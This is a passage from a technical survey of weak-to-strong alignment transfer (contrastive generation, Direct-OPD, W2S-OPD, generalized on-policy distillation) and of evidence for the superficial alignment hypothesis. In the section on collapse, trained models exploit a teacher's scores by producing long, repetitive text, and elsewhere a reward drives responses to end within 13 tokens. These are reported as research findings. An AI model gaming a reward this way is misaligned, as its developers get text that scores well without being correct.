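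*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* justifies the first stage by linking contrastive decoding, the general name for choosing tokens by comparing two models, to implicit reward. The token score above equals

(1 − α) · δₜ + α · log p₁(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

so a smaller α gives more weight to the implicit reward. The paper offers a proof that the expected implicit reward rises as α falls, but one step of the proof replaces this score with a slightly different one. For random sampling from the actual score, the claim can fail. If alignment raised one of two possible tokens from 60% to 90%, the ratios are 1.5 and 0.25. Sampling in proportion to the ratios, as α = 0 requires, picks the rewarded token 86% of the time, less often than the aligned model does by itself. ConG avoids this problem by always taking the highest-scoring token. For any given text so far, lowering α then can't lead to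 a token with a lower δₜ. It still doesn't guarantee the highest total Δ, since a good first token can lead to poor later ones.

In the experiments, the implicit reward rose steadily as α fell. The score from a separately trained reward model stayed high for α between 0 and 0.5 and dropped beyond that. Large models learned best from text generated with α between 0.3 and 0.5 (a strength k between 2 and 3.3). The small models' responses stayed about the same length at every α, so in this test the contrast improved the reward-model score without lengthening them.

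Length still seems to explain part of the large models' improvement. After both stages, the 7B Qwen model's raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose 21.7 points, from 30.2% to 51.9%, but its length-controlled rate rose only 10.7 points, from 32.3% to 43.0%. The Llama model's raw rate rose 13.1 points and its length-controlled rate rose 10.2. On Arena-Hard, correcting for style reduced the Qwen model's gain from 21.1 to 16.2 points.

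The comparison with WSPO in the previous section doesn't show how much of ConG's lead came from better text and how much from the training objective. Running WSPO on the contrastively generated responses would separate the two. The ConG experiments also didn't include emulated fine-tuning or weak-to-strong search with the same small pairs, so they don't show whether the 7B model gained more from training on the pair's text than it would have from the pair's guidance during generation.

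## Applying the shift to the large model's own responses

WSPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so the large model gets no feedback on mistakes that occur only in its own writing. In 2026, several groups moved to on-policy training, in which the large model writes new responses throughout training and the small pair scores them. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the name Delta-OPD for the reward these methods share, and lists Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD as the versions that train a stronger model from a weaker one. Generating the new responses takes additional compute, which WSPO avoids.

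### On-policy distillation

Both methods are variants of on-policy distillation (OPD), which trains a model to match a teacher's next-token probabilities on text that the model has written itself. The model writes a response, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position, and training reduces the divergence KL(P ‖ p₁) between the two distributions. In effect, each token yₜ earns the reward

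log p₁(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log P(yₜ|x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

If the model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −1.39 and training makes the token less likely. Strictly, a token should also get credit for the rewards of all later tokens, because it influences what follows. Yang and colleagues note that current implementations usually use only the token's own reward.

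The off-policy alternative is to fine-tune on the teacher's responses. The model then learns to continue good text, but its training never covers what follows its own errors. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches with a 30-billion-parameter teacher, averaging accuracy over four sets of competition mathematics problems. A 1.7B model rose from 8.8% to 13.5% with fine-tuning and to 23.1% with OPD. A 4B model rose from 15.4% to 35.1% with fine-tuning and to 42.6% with OPD.

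OPD's advantage over fine-tuning was much smaller when the teacher was no larger than the model it trained. Yang and colleagues also merged a 4B mathematics teacher and a 4B coding teacher into one 4B model. OPD scored 46.4% on mathematics, compared with 44.3% for fine-tuning, and the two were level on code. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a 4B teacher trained an 8B model. OPD scored 46.5% on mathematics and 58.7% on code, compared with 45.7% and 59.7% for fine-tuning.

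These comparisons don't isolate the effect of on-policy training, because OPD also uses the teacher's probabilities, while fine-tuning uses only the tokens the teacher chose. They also test ordinary distillation rather than a reward based on Δ. Neither the Direct-OPD nor the W2S-OPD experiments include WSPO as a baseline, so it is unclear how much such a reward gains from on-policy training.

### Why matching the small model's final policy fails

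Feng and colleagues trained a large model with a teacher that was worse than it. The large model was R1-Distill-7B, a reasoning model that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024. The teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which other researchers had produced from R1-Distill-1.5B by reinforcement learning and which scored 51.3%. Ordinary OPD lowered the 7B model's score to about 50%. This drop is consistent with OPD's objective, because the loss is lowest when the large model matches the teacher exactly.

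*Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) splits the OPD reward into two parts, which helps explain the failure:

log p₁ − log P = (log p₁ − log p₀) + (log p₀ − log P)

The first bracketed term is the small pair's shift. The second pulls the large model toward the small model as it was before alignment. In this experiment, that earlier model was R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored only 28.5%.

The two parts can have opposite signs. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the shift for A is −0.51, but the pull toward p₀ is +0.92, so OPD gives A a reward of +0.41 even though alignment made A less likely in the small model. Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD keep the shift and replace the pull toward p₀ with a pull toward the large model's own starting point.

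Much of the difference between a teacher and the model it trains is in style. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4B teacher with a 1.7B model on 8,192 mathematics responses. The average absolute difference in log-probability was 1.23 at style tokens, such as discourse phrases and formatting, and 0.35 at mathematical tokens. OPD therefore gives each style token about 3.5 times as much weight as each mathematical token.

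A shift between two checkpoints doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Fang and colleagues also measured how far the 1.7B model had moved from its pretrained version, and found that it had changed 4.1 times as much at style tokens as at mathematical ones. That shift covers all of post-training, though, and a shift from reinforcement learning alone, as in Direct-OPD, may involve less change in style.

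### Generalized OPD and the choice of reference model

In February 2026, before either weak-to-strong method, Yang and colleagues had shown that OPD is a special case of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Their generalized OPD adds a reference model, ref, and a factor λ on the reward, and maximizes

E[λ · (log p₁(y|x) − log ref(y|x))] − KL(P ‖ ref)

When λ = 1, the reference cancels and the method reduces to ordinary OPD. At other values, the optimum is proportional to ref · (p₁/ref)^λ, so it depends on the reference. When λ is above 1, which Yang and colleagues call reward extrapolation or ExOPD, the trained model should move past the teacher in the direction from the reference to the teacher.

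Yang and colleagues first tested this with a 4B model and a teacher made from it by reinforcement learning. The natural reference is the model before that training, so the reward is the shift Δ. The teacher averaged 46.0% on the four mathematics benchmarks, ordinary OPD reached 46.5%, and training with λ = 1.25 reached 48.0%. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher's average only to 46.9%, so the teacher's short training doesn't explain the difference. Training could become unstable at λ = 1.5, and they suggest that this happens because the model exploits tokens whose log-ratio is too high. Responses also grew longer as λ increased, which fits the length bias described earlier.

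When the teacher and the trained model differ in size, the choice of reference matters. Yang and colleagues by default use the trained model's starting checkpoint, but they argue that this makes the reward noisy because the log-ratio then includes every difference in knowledge and capacity between the two models. To correct this, they instead use the teacher's checkpoint from before its own reinforcement learning, which turns the reward back into Δ. With a 4B teacher and a 1.7B model, the correction consistently improved results.

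Correcting the reward isn't enough for weak-to-strong training, because the KL penalty still uses the same reference model. The table shows each objective applied to the example with three responses.

| Method | Target is proportional to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OPD | p₁ | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Generalized OPD, λ = 1.25, reference P₀ | P₀ · (p₁/P₀)^1.25 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
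| Generalized OPD, λ = 1.25, reference p₀ | p₀ · (p₁/p₀)^1.25 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Shift added to the large model, k = 1 | P₀ · p₁/p₀ | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

With P₀ as the reference, extrapolation pushes the large model away from its starting point and makes A even more likely than under the teacher. With p₀ as the reference, A becomes less likely, but the target contains only the small pair and doesn't use the large model's knowledge. That is acceptable when the teacher is the better model, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but a large model with a weak teacher needs the target in the last row.

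Whether extrapolation helps also depends on the teacher. In Fang and colleagues' tests, ExOPD did better than OPD in four of five combinations of teacher and trained model. In the fifth, which used a teacher from the MiMo family to train Qwen3-1.7B, ExOPD averaged 44.4% and OPD 50.7%.

### How Direct-OPD trains the large model

Direct-OPD, published in July 2026, starts from the objective

E[Δ(x, y)] − α · KL(P ‖ P₀)

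whose optimum is the target P* with strength k = 1/α. In practice, each training step works on single tokens:

1. The large model writes four responses to each of 64 prompts and stops after 2,048 tokens.
2. At every position, the method takes the 16 tokens that the large model considers most likely and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. The two small models score these 16 tokens, and each token's reward is its own log-ratio δ.
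4. The update weights each token's reward by its rescaled probability, while the KL penalty holds the large model near P₀.

Suppose only three tokens are plausible, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards −0.2, 0.5 and 0. The average reward is 0.03. The update raises the second token's probability, lowers the first's, and barely changes the third's. Scoring all the candidates gives a less noisy update than scoring only the token the model sampled. Limiting the candidates to 16 keeps out tokens that the large model would almost never write.

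The penalty is essential. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) points out that a reward made of the log-ratio alone has no term that depends on the model in training, so the model ends up putting all its probability on the token with the highest reward. Its method subtracts the average reward at each position and ignores tokens on which the shift and the ordinary OPD reward disagree. Direct-OPD instead relies on the pull toward P₀.

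If training credits each token only with its own δ and also applies the penalty token by token, the best distribution at each position is proportional to P₀ · exp(kδ), the same distribution that emulated fine-tuning samples from. In the earlier algebra example, the large model would then use its best method less often, whereas the full objective would make it use that method more often. On-policy training alone therefore doesn't remove the mismatch between the two models' abilities. Crediting each token with later rewards as well would address the mismatch, but the summed rewards are much noisier.

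The right α depends on the size of Δ, which varies between pairs of small models. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust α during training. After each batch, they compute the average reward over the candidate tokens, weighted by the large model's probabilities. They raise α by 1% if this average is positive and lower it by 1% if it is negative, keeping α between 0.5 and 2.5. The strength k thus stays between 0.4 and 2, far below the 10 that WSPO used.

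One can see what this rule does by rewriting the average reward. Over all possible next tokens, it equals

KL(P ‖ p₀) − KL(P ‖ p₁)

The reward is negative when the large model's predictions are closer to those of the small model before alignment than after it, and positive when the reverse is true. The rule loosens the penalty when the reward is negative and tightens it when the reward is positive, which steers the large model toward a point about equally far from both versions of the small model. In the experiments, the average reward drifted toward zero, though the derivation does not show that this is the best place to stop.

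### Results of Direct-OPD

Feng and colleagues trained three large models with the shift from R1-Distill-1.5B to JustRL-1.5B. They also trained two of them with the shift that QuestA, a reinforcement-learning method, produced in Nemotron-1.5B. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the aligned small models for comparison.

| Model | AIME 2024, before | AIME 2024, after | AIME 2025, before | AIME 2025, after |
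|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL small pair | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained with it | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with it | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| R1-Distill-7B, trained with it | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| QuestA small pair | 61.8 | 72.5 | 49.5 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained with it | 48.3 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| R1-Distill-7B, trained with it | 56.3 | 61.2 | 39.5 | 44.0 |

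The results for Qwen3-4B and R1-Distill-7B with the JustRL pair are the strongest evidence for weak-to-strong transfer, because both models already outscored the small aligned model. The same shift that lowered the 7B model's score by almost 7 points under OPD now raised it by more than 6. Each score averages 32 responses to each of 30 problems, so random sampling alone gives a standard error of up to 1.6 points. Most of the gains are well beyond that, but the 3.2-point gain for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 is less certain.

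With the QuestA pair, even the small model before alignment outscored both larger models. R1-Distill-7B ended at 61.2% on AIME, more than 11 points below the 1.5B model whose shift it had learned from. The experiment shows that the method works with a second small pair, but not that a weak model can improve a stronger one.

The small models didn't meet the conditions for reading Δ as a reward. The KL coefficient was zero in Feng and colleagues' own reinforcement-learning runs and in the run that produced the 4B expert for W2S-OPD. The derivation motivated trying Δ on larger models, but the evidence that Δ improved them is experimental.

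Feng and colleagues also compared Direct-OPD with reinforcement learning on the large model itself. On 32 A100 GPUs, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours for R1-Distill-1.5B and about 320 hours for R1-Distill-7B. Transferring the small model's shift to the large model took another 4 hours on 8 GPUs. Including the small model's training, Direct-OPD used about 5,150 GPU-hours, about half as many as the roughly 10,240 that reinforcement learning on the large model used.

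The 7B model scored higher on AIME 2025 with transfer than with direct training for the same number of reinforcement-learning steps. Transfers from checkpoints at 600 steps or later also did better than direct training for the same elapsed time, while the checkpoint at 300 steps gave a weaker shift. In a test with Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode, where they answer without first writing a long chain of reasoning, transfer from 1.7B to 4B only matched direct training, with both scoring 63.5%.

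### When the reward stops being reliable

To check whether the large model had simply learned a weaker imitation of JustRL-1.5B, Feng and colleagues measured what share of its most likely next tokens were also among the small model's. This overlap rose during training for R1-Distill-7B, which belongs to the same family as the pair. It stayed lower for the Qwen3 models, although they improved too. The large models' predictions also remained reasonably random, so the gains did not come from concentrating on a few safe tokens.

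Training on longer responses improved accuracy less. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 42.6% on the two AIME years before training. After 40 steps, it averaged 48.8% with training responses cut off at about 2,000 tokens, and 45.6% with a limit of about 6,000. Yet the model trained on longer responses had moved further toward the aligned small model's preferences, as measured on 64 long responses. Feng and colleagues suggest that the small pair's scores become unreliable late in a response, when the text no longer resembles what the small models would write.

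Because of the short limit, training mostly scores the beginning of the large model's responses. Feng and colleagues allow up to 31,744 tokens in their tests, and a reasoning model often needs many thousands to reach an answer. Still, on the same 64 responses, the model trained with the 2,000-token limit favoured the tokens that alignment had made more likely, and it did so across all 16,000 or so positions, well beyond the part that received rewards.

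A higher average reward did not reliably mean higher accuracy either. Across runs with different fixed values of α, a higher reward came with the best accuracy for one combination of models and poor accuracy for another. The rewritten average is the divergence from p₀ minus the divergence from p₁, so it can rise even as both divergences grow. If they are 0.5 and 0.1, the reward is 0.4. If they are 6 and 5, the reward is 1, although the large model has drifted far from both small models and their log-ratio is mostly noise. Developers thus can't choose α or decide when to stop training by watching the reward, and need some problems with known answers to check accuracy. Even an accurately measured shift may not help. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) notes that what improved a weak model need not raise a stronger model's accuracy.

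### W2S-OPD and its three kinds of contrast

Yu and colleagues' method, also from July 2026, builds an artificial teacher instead of a reward. At each position it combines three frozen models:

proxy teacher ∝ P₀ · (p₊/p₋)^α

Here p₊ and p₋ are a better and a worse small model, and α is the strength that the other sections call k. Proxy-tuning uses the same formula to steer a model during generation. The large model writes its own responses and learns to match the proxy teacher on them by ordinary OPD, so the finished model runs without the teacher. Because the proxy teacher starts from P₀, a pair of identical small models would leave the large model unchanged.

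Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD thus have the same token-by-token target distribution when their strengths match. To reach it, W2S-OPD compares whole distributions over the proxy teacher's 32 most likely tokens, while Direct-OPD weights rewards over the large model's 16 most likely tokens. W2S-OPD also keeps α fixed, at 1 for mathematics and 0.75 for code. When Yu and colleagues varied α, low values did worse than ordinary OPD, moderate values did best, and higher values reduced accuracy on most benchmarks.

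The pair doesn't have to come from alignment. Yu and colleagues tried three kinds of contrast, always with Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode as the large model. Its initial scores were 17.0% on four mathematics benchmarks and 57.6% on three coding benchmarks.

| Better model | Worse model | Better model's mathematics score | 8B model after training, mathematics | 8B model after training, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
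| 4B after reinforcement learning | 4B before it | 48.8 | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 14.9 | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| 4B given a correct hint | 4B given a wrong hint | 14.9 without a hint | 18.4 | 58.7 |

The contrast in the first row gave by far the largest gain, but it is weak-to-strong only in size. The 4B expert was already much better at mathematics, scoring 48.8%, almost three times the 8B model's starting score. Copying the expert with OPD raised the 8B model's score to 46.5%, achieving 85% of the improvement from W2S-OPD. W2S-OPD scored 5.3 points higher than OPD, which put the 8B model above the expert. On code, W2S-OPD came close to the expert's 61.5% but did not reach it.

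The 8B model's low starting score is also a poor measure of what it could do. In non-thinking mode, Qwen3-4B scored 21.6% on AIME 2024. In Feng and colleagues' tests, a model of the same name scored 72.5%, presumably with thinking switched on and a higher output limit. The 8B model may therefore have partly learned from the expert to reason at length, which it could already do in thinking mode.

The contrast between the 4B and 0.6B models is a cleaner test, because both scored below the 8B model and neither had extra training. Training on it raised the 8B model's mathematics score by 6 points. A contrast between 4B and 1.7B models raised it by 4.7, so a wider gap in ability gave a somewhat larger gain. Here, Δ rewards responses to which the larger model assigns a higher probability than the smaller one does. Almost half of the total improvement came from one competition, HMMT in November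 2025, where accuracy rose from 9.0% to 20.1%. Training on a contrast unrelated to ability could help show whether responses simply became longer.

The hint contrast uses one small model twice, once with a correct solution in its prompt and once with a wrong one. The method needs a reference solution for every training problem, so the supervision doesn't come from the small model alone. The gain is also small, at 1.4 points.

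To see what each contrast encourages, Yu and colleagues looked at the 1% of tokens with the highest log-ratios in 200 solutions. An automatic classifier labeled 8.6% of all tokens as planning and 40.7% as carrying out steps. Among the top tokens for the expert pair, 15.7% were planning and 24.0% were carrying out steps. For the hint pair, 16.4% of the top tokens belonged to the final answer, compared with 3.8% of all tokens, as one would expect when a hint gives the answer away.

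The mathematics training also helped outside mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the 8B model's score rose from 38.9% to 56.5%, slightly above the 54.4% it reached with OPD. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, its score rose from 26.3% to 27.0%, while OPD lowered it to 25.9%. The IFBench differences are too small to show that one method preserves general ability better.

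Each training step took 1,043 seconds on two B200 GPUs, 20% slower than OPD, because the method runs three frozen models. At that rate, the 100 steps would take about 58 GPU-hours, not counting the reinforcement learning for the 4B expert.

The models trained in the WSPO, ConG, Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, although decoding-time methods have steered models with 70 billion. In W2S-OPD, the better small model was half the size of the large one. It is still an open question how much the method would help a model a hundred times larger than its small pair.

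### Collapse into text that satisfies the teacher

On-policy training can lead the large model to produce whatever scores well, and the results can be bizarre. For example, in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026), Cui, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model, using ordinary OPD with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. Afterwards, 99.4% of the model's responses reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 38% contained severe repetition. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own responses reached the limit, and none contained severe repetition.

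The training loss had converged as smoothly as in a successful run. The problem was in the teacher's scores, and it existed before training. Cui and colleagues sorted the untrained model's responses by the average reward the teacher gave them. The top-scoring tenth were almost never correct, and were much longer and more repetitive than the rest. Such responses were rare at first, but OPD made them common. A teacher that generates good text can therefore still give unreliable scores to text it would never generate.

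With a different pair of models, JustRL-1.5B gave higher rewards to correct and shorter responses by R1-Distill-1.5B, and OPD raised that model's accuracy on three years of AIME from 20.9% to 37.1%. But Cui and colleagues found that the model could not solve any new problems after training. Given up to 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 73, including every one that the trained model solved. Training made correct answers easier to sample, which is a large practical gain but is different from learning to solve harder problems.

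Two changes reduced the collapse without replacing the teacher. Ignoring responses that hit the length limit raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about a tenth of the responses then contributed to training. Starting from a fine-tuned model, which rarely produced repetitive text, avoided the collapse and reached 16.4%, partly because that model was better to begin with.

Cui and colleagues didn't test a reward based on Δ, which might be less vulnerable to this failure. Once a text starts repeating itself, the next token is easy to predict, so a teacher gives it a high probability. Both models in a small pair would do so too, and the subtraction in Δ would cancel most of the effect. The penalty is also much stronger in Direct-OPD, where α is at least 0.5, than in the collapse experiments, where the coefficient was 0.001.

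A log-ratio can still be exploited in other ways. Fang and colleagues rewarded a 1.7B model for moving away from its own pretrained version, with no teacher to check the direction and no KL penalty. Accuracy fell to zero on all six mathematics benchmarks, and every response ended within 13 tokens. This is an extreme case, because their reward changed along with the model, while the Δ of a frozen pair is fixed. One of Cui and colleagues' remedies, ignoring responses that are cut off, would be hard to apply to Direct-OPD, because a limit of 2,048 tokens would cut off most of a reasoning model's training responses and leave little to train on.

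## The superficial alignment hypothesis as a reason to expect transfer

The derivation of the implicit reward doesn't explain why a small model's shift should suit a larger model with different abilities. One explanation starts from the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that alignment mostly teaches a model how to present what it already knows. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, suggest that such restyling may follow a pattern common to many models, and for that reason they tried to move it from a smaller model to a larger one. Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

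1. Alignment selects a style and format for responses and adds little knowledge or ability.
2. A change of style and format alters the log-probabilities of small and large models in similar ways.
3. A small model's shift can therefore stand in for the shift that alignment would have caused in the large model.

Most research on the hypothesis concerns only the premise that alignment adds little. Few studies compare models of different sizes, although the argument for transfer depends on that comparison.

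### The LIMA experiment

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They reasoned that if this is right, a small set of good examples should be enough to align a model.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and responses, without reinforcement learning, and called the resulting model LIMA. Of these examples, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, the researchers wrote 200, and 50 came from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts covered many subjects, while the responses kept to the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated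 LIMA's response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

The result supports the premise that alignment adds little, but only indirectly. A model that learns to answer well from 1,000 examples probably had most of the necessary knowledge already. However, the test measured which response people preferred, mostly on everyday requests, so it doesn't show whether the same holds for mathematics or code.

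### Where alignment changes the next token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined the change token by token. They had an aligned model answer a question, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the pretrained model the same preceding text and recorded how highly it ranked the aligned model's token. They called a position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

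Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of positions were unshifted between Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 14.5% were marginal, and 7.8% were shifted. Two other pairs of 7B models had similarly few shifted positions. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", or belonged to refusals and warnings. Names and facts mostly appeared at unshifted positions. The two models differed most near the start of a response.

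This is direct evidence that alignment changes style more often than content, but it understates the change in two ways. First, the pretrained model only has to continue answers that the aligned model has already begun, and it might never have started such answers by itself. Second, a token's probability can change without changing its rank. If alignment raises a top-ranked token from 50% to 90%, the position counts as unshifted but adds 0.59 to Δ. At Lin and colleagues' rates, a 400-token response has about 311 unshifted positions, and an average increase of only 0.05 at each would add more than 15. We therefore can't tell from the share of shifted positions how much of Δ comes from style.

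The answer also depends on how the model was trained. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same procedure to models trained for reasoning, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. GRPO changed the pretrained model's token choices much less than fine-tuning did. A substantial part of the change from fine-tuning was in what to say and how to present it. The shifts that Direct-OPD transfers come from reinforcement learning, so they may contain less of the restyling the argument relies on.

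Fine-tuning seems to change a model in a fairly uniform way. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) found that, in more than 900 runs of full fine-tuning, training moved every input in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the shared direction, where 1 is a perfect match. Hamidieh and colleagues found that the log-ratios of their reinforcement-learning runs varied along fewer directions than the rewards that produced them. But both results describe changes within a single model, so they don't show that different models change in the same way.

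### Reasoning improves with more data

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested the hypothesis on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multi-step questions. Performance kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law.

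They then had GPT-4o classify the errors of the fine-tuned Llama 3 models. Training on 100 examples fixed most of the formatting errors, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. They also trained Llama 3 8B on either the 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, and the mathematics-trained model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their responses to the same problems, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics-trained model's in 0.24%. Preference tests like the one in *LIMA* can therefore miss large differences in reasoning.

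Raghavendra and colleagues also tried to teach Llama 3 8B about 100 news events from after its pretraining. A model first trained on multi-step questions learned and used the new facts better than the pretrained model did. They conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They acknowledge, though, that better reasoning after fine-tuning might come from applying existing abilities more reliably, so a weaker form of the hypothesis is still tenable.

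### Measuring how superficial alignment is

Chen and colleagues tried to separate the superficial part of alignment from the rest. They define the superficial part as whatever a pretrained model can learn by changing only its last layer, which turns the network's internal representation into token scores. They trained only that layer to match the aligned model's predictions. For Llama 2 7B and 13B, this removed toxic and harmful responses as completely as full alignment did. It also achieved 58% of full alignment's improvement in mathematics and 78% of its improvement on TruthfulQA.

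One of their examples shows what was missing. Asked for the total price of some pastries, the model with the new last layer set out the calculation step by step, as the aligned model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. The new layer matched the aligned model almost perfectly over the first ten or so tokens and less well later. (A separate claim, that safety training changes little beyond those first tokens, is known as shallow safety alignment.)

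These percentages depend on the choice of the last layer as the boundary. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition that doesn't refer to any part of the network. The complexity of a task T at performance level δ, given a model with weights θ, is

C(T, δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

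According to the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program can be done with a short one that uses a pretrained model. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples, or extra weights for the model. No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so experiments give only upper bounds on its length.

Some of these bounds are low. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, enabled the pretrained Olmo3 32B to solve 72.2% of GSM8K problems. Without a program, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6%. Reaching a model's best score could take a far larger program, about 6 gigabytes for SmolLM3 3B on GSM8K.

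The definition explains how the earlier studies can both be right. A little information can produce a good score, as LIMA suggests, while the last improvements require much more, as Raghavendra and colleagues found. "Superficial" is also a matter of degree under this definition, since Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to name a program length or score that would count as superficial.

Transfer depends on a program's contents as well as its length. The shortest successful programs were mostly prompts, which can also be given to another model. The longest contained weights that fit only one model. Even the same prompt can affect two models differently. An instruction to work step by step may help a larger model start solving problems but only make a smaller model's wrong answers longer.

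### Comparing the changes in small and large models

In *Cross-model Control*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) directly measured how similarly fine-tuning shifts the token probabilities of different models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on the same 52,000 instructions and GPT-4 responses, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For 50 prompts, they then calculated how much fine-tuning had changed the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position of a response.

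They compared these changes using the Sinkhorn divergence, which measures how far the points in one collection must move to match another. The distance between the two Llama models was 0.66. When they trained the 7B model on GSM8K instead, the distance rose to 3.52. Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B were almost as close as the two Llama models, at 0.75, so the training data mattered much more than the model's size or family.

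This is the most direct support for the premise that models of different sizes change alike, but the test is lenient. The Sinkhorn divergence is based on the overall match with the smallest total distance, which need not pair each point with its exact counterpart. Mathematics training is also a very different point of comparison, and the study gives no distance for two training runs of the same model. The two models differ in size only by a factor of about two. A low distance also doesn't show that the shifts would rank two good responses in the same order.

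In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) covered wider gaps in model size, but compared aligned models instead of the shifts caused by alignment. They measured how often the large aligned model's chosen token was among the small aligned model's top three, using only positions where that token was outside the large pretrained model's top three.

| Family | Small and large model | Mathematics | General knowledge | Open-ended instructions |
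|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7B and 70B | 82.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 2B and 27B | 87.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 38.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% |

The OLMo models agreed least even though they were closest in relative size, so a small size ratio doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. The test also doesn't show whether the small models learned these choices during alignment or would have made them before it.

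Fei and colleagues used this agreement to steer large pretrained models. The large model writes the response, and the small aligned model supplies a word whenever the large model is unsure of the next token. With about a tenth of the text coming from Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 2 70B averaged 57.9% on eleven benchmarks, slightly more than the aligned 70B model's 56.7%. On a task that requires joining the last letters of several words, Gemma 2 27B alone solved 6.7% of the problems and the aligned 2B model alone solved 4.7%, but together they solved 86.0%. The large model evidently had the ability but needed help using it. These results support the premise that alignment adds little, at least for these tasks, but the method doesn't use Δ. In a smaller comparison, it outperformed proxy-tuning, which does, for all three model families.

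Chen and colleagues tested whether the superficial change carries over to a larger model. They fitted a rule to the pretrained and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B. The rule uses only the pretrained model's highest token scores to predict how alignment changes a model's token scores. They then applied the rule to the pretrained 13B model.

| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K, correct | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
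|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.6% | 23% |
| With the rule from the 7B pair | 16.8% | 55% |
| With its own superficial change | 22.6% | 55% |
| Fully aligned | 32.4% | 71% |

On TruthfulQA, the superficial change taken from the 7B model worked as well as the 13B model's own. In mathematics, it produced 40% of the gain from full alignment, compared with 62% for the 13B model's own. So even the superficial change was partly specific to the 7B model. Using only the highest-scoring tokens improved transfer, because the scores of unlikely tokens were less consistent between the two sizes. Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD also restrict training to likely tokens, which may help them for the same reason.

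The alignment shift from a much smaller model can make a large model worse. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a 110-million-parameter model and used proxy-tuning to add the resulting shift to larger models. On AlpacaEval, with DaVinci003 as the opponent, the win rate of Llama 2 7B rose from 4.2% to 8.5%, but that of Llama 2 70B fell from 11.6% to 8.6%. They then trained the same small model to correct the output of a frozen Llama 2 7B. Adding that correction to the 70B model raised its win rate to 49.8%. A tiny network can therefore represent a change that helps a model hundreds of times larger, even though the shift from its own alignment may not help.

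Raghavendra and colleagues also found that larger models started from a higher score and, in some cases, gained more from each additional example. The same data can therefore change a large model in ways that it doesn't change a small one.

### Does transfer depend on the hypothesis?

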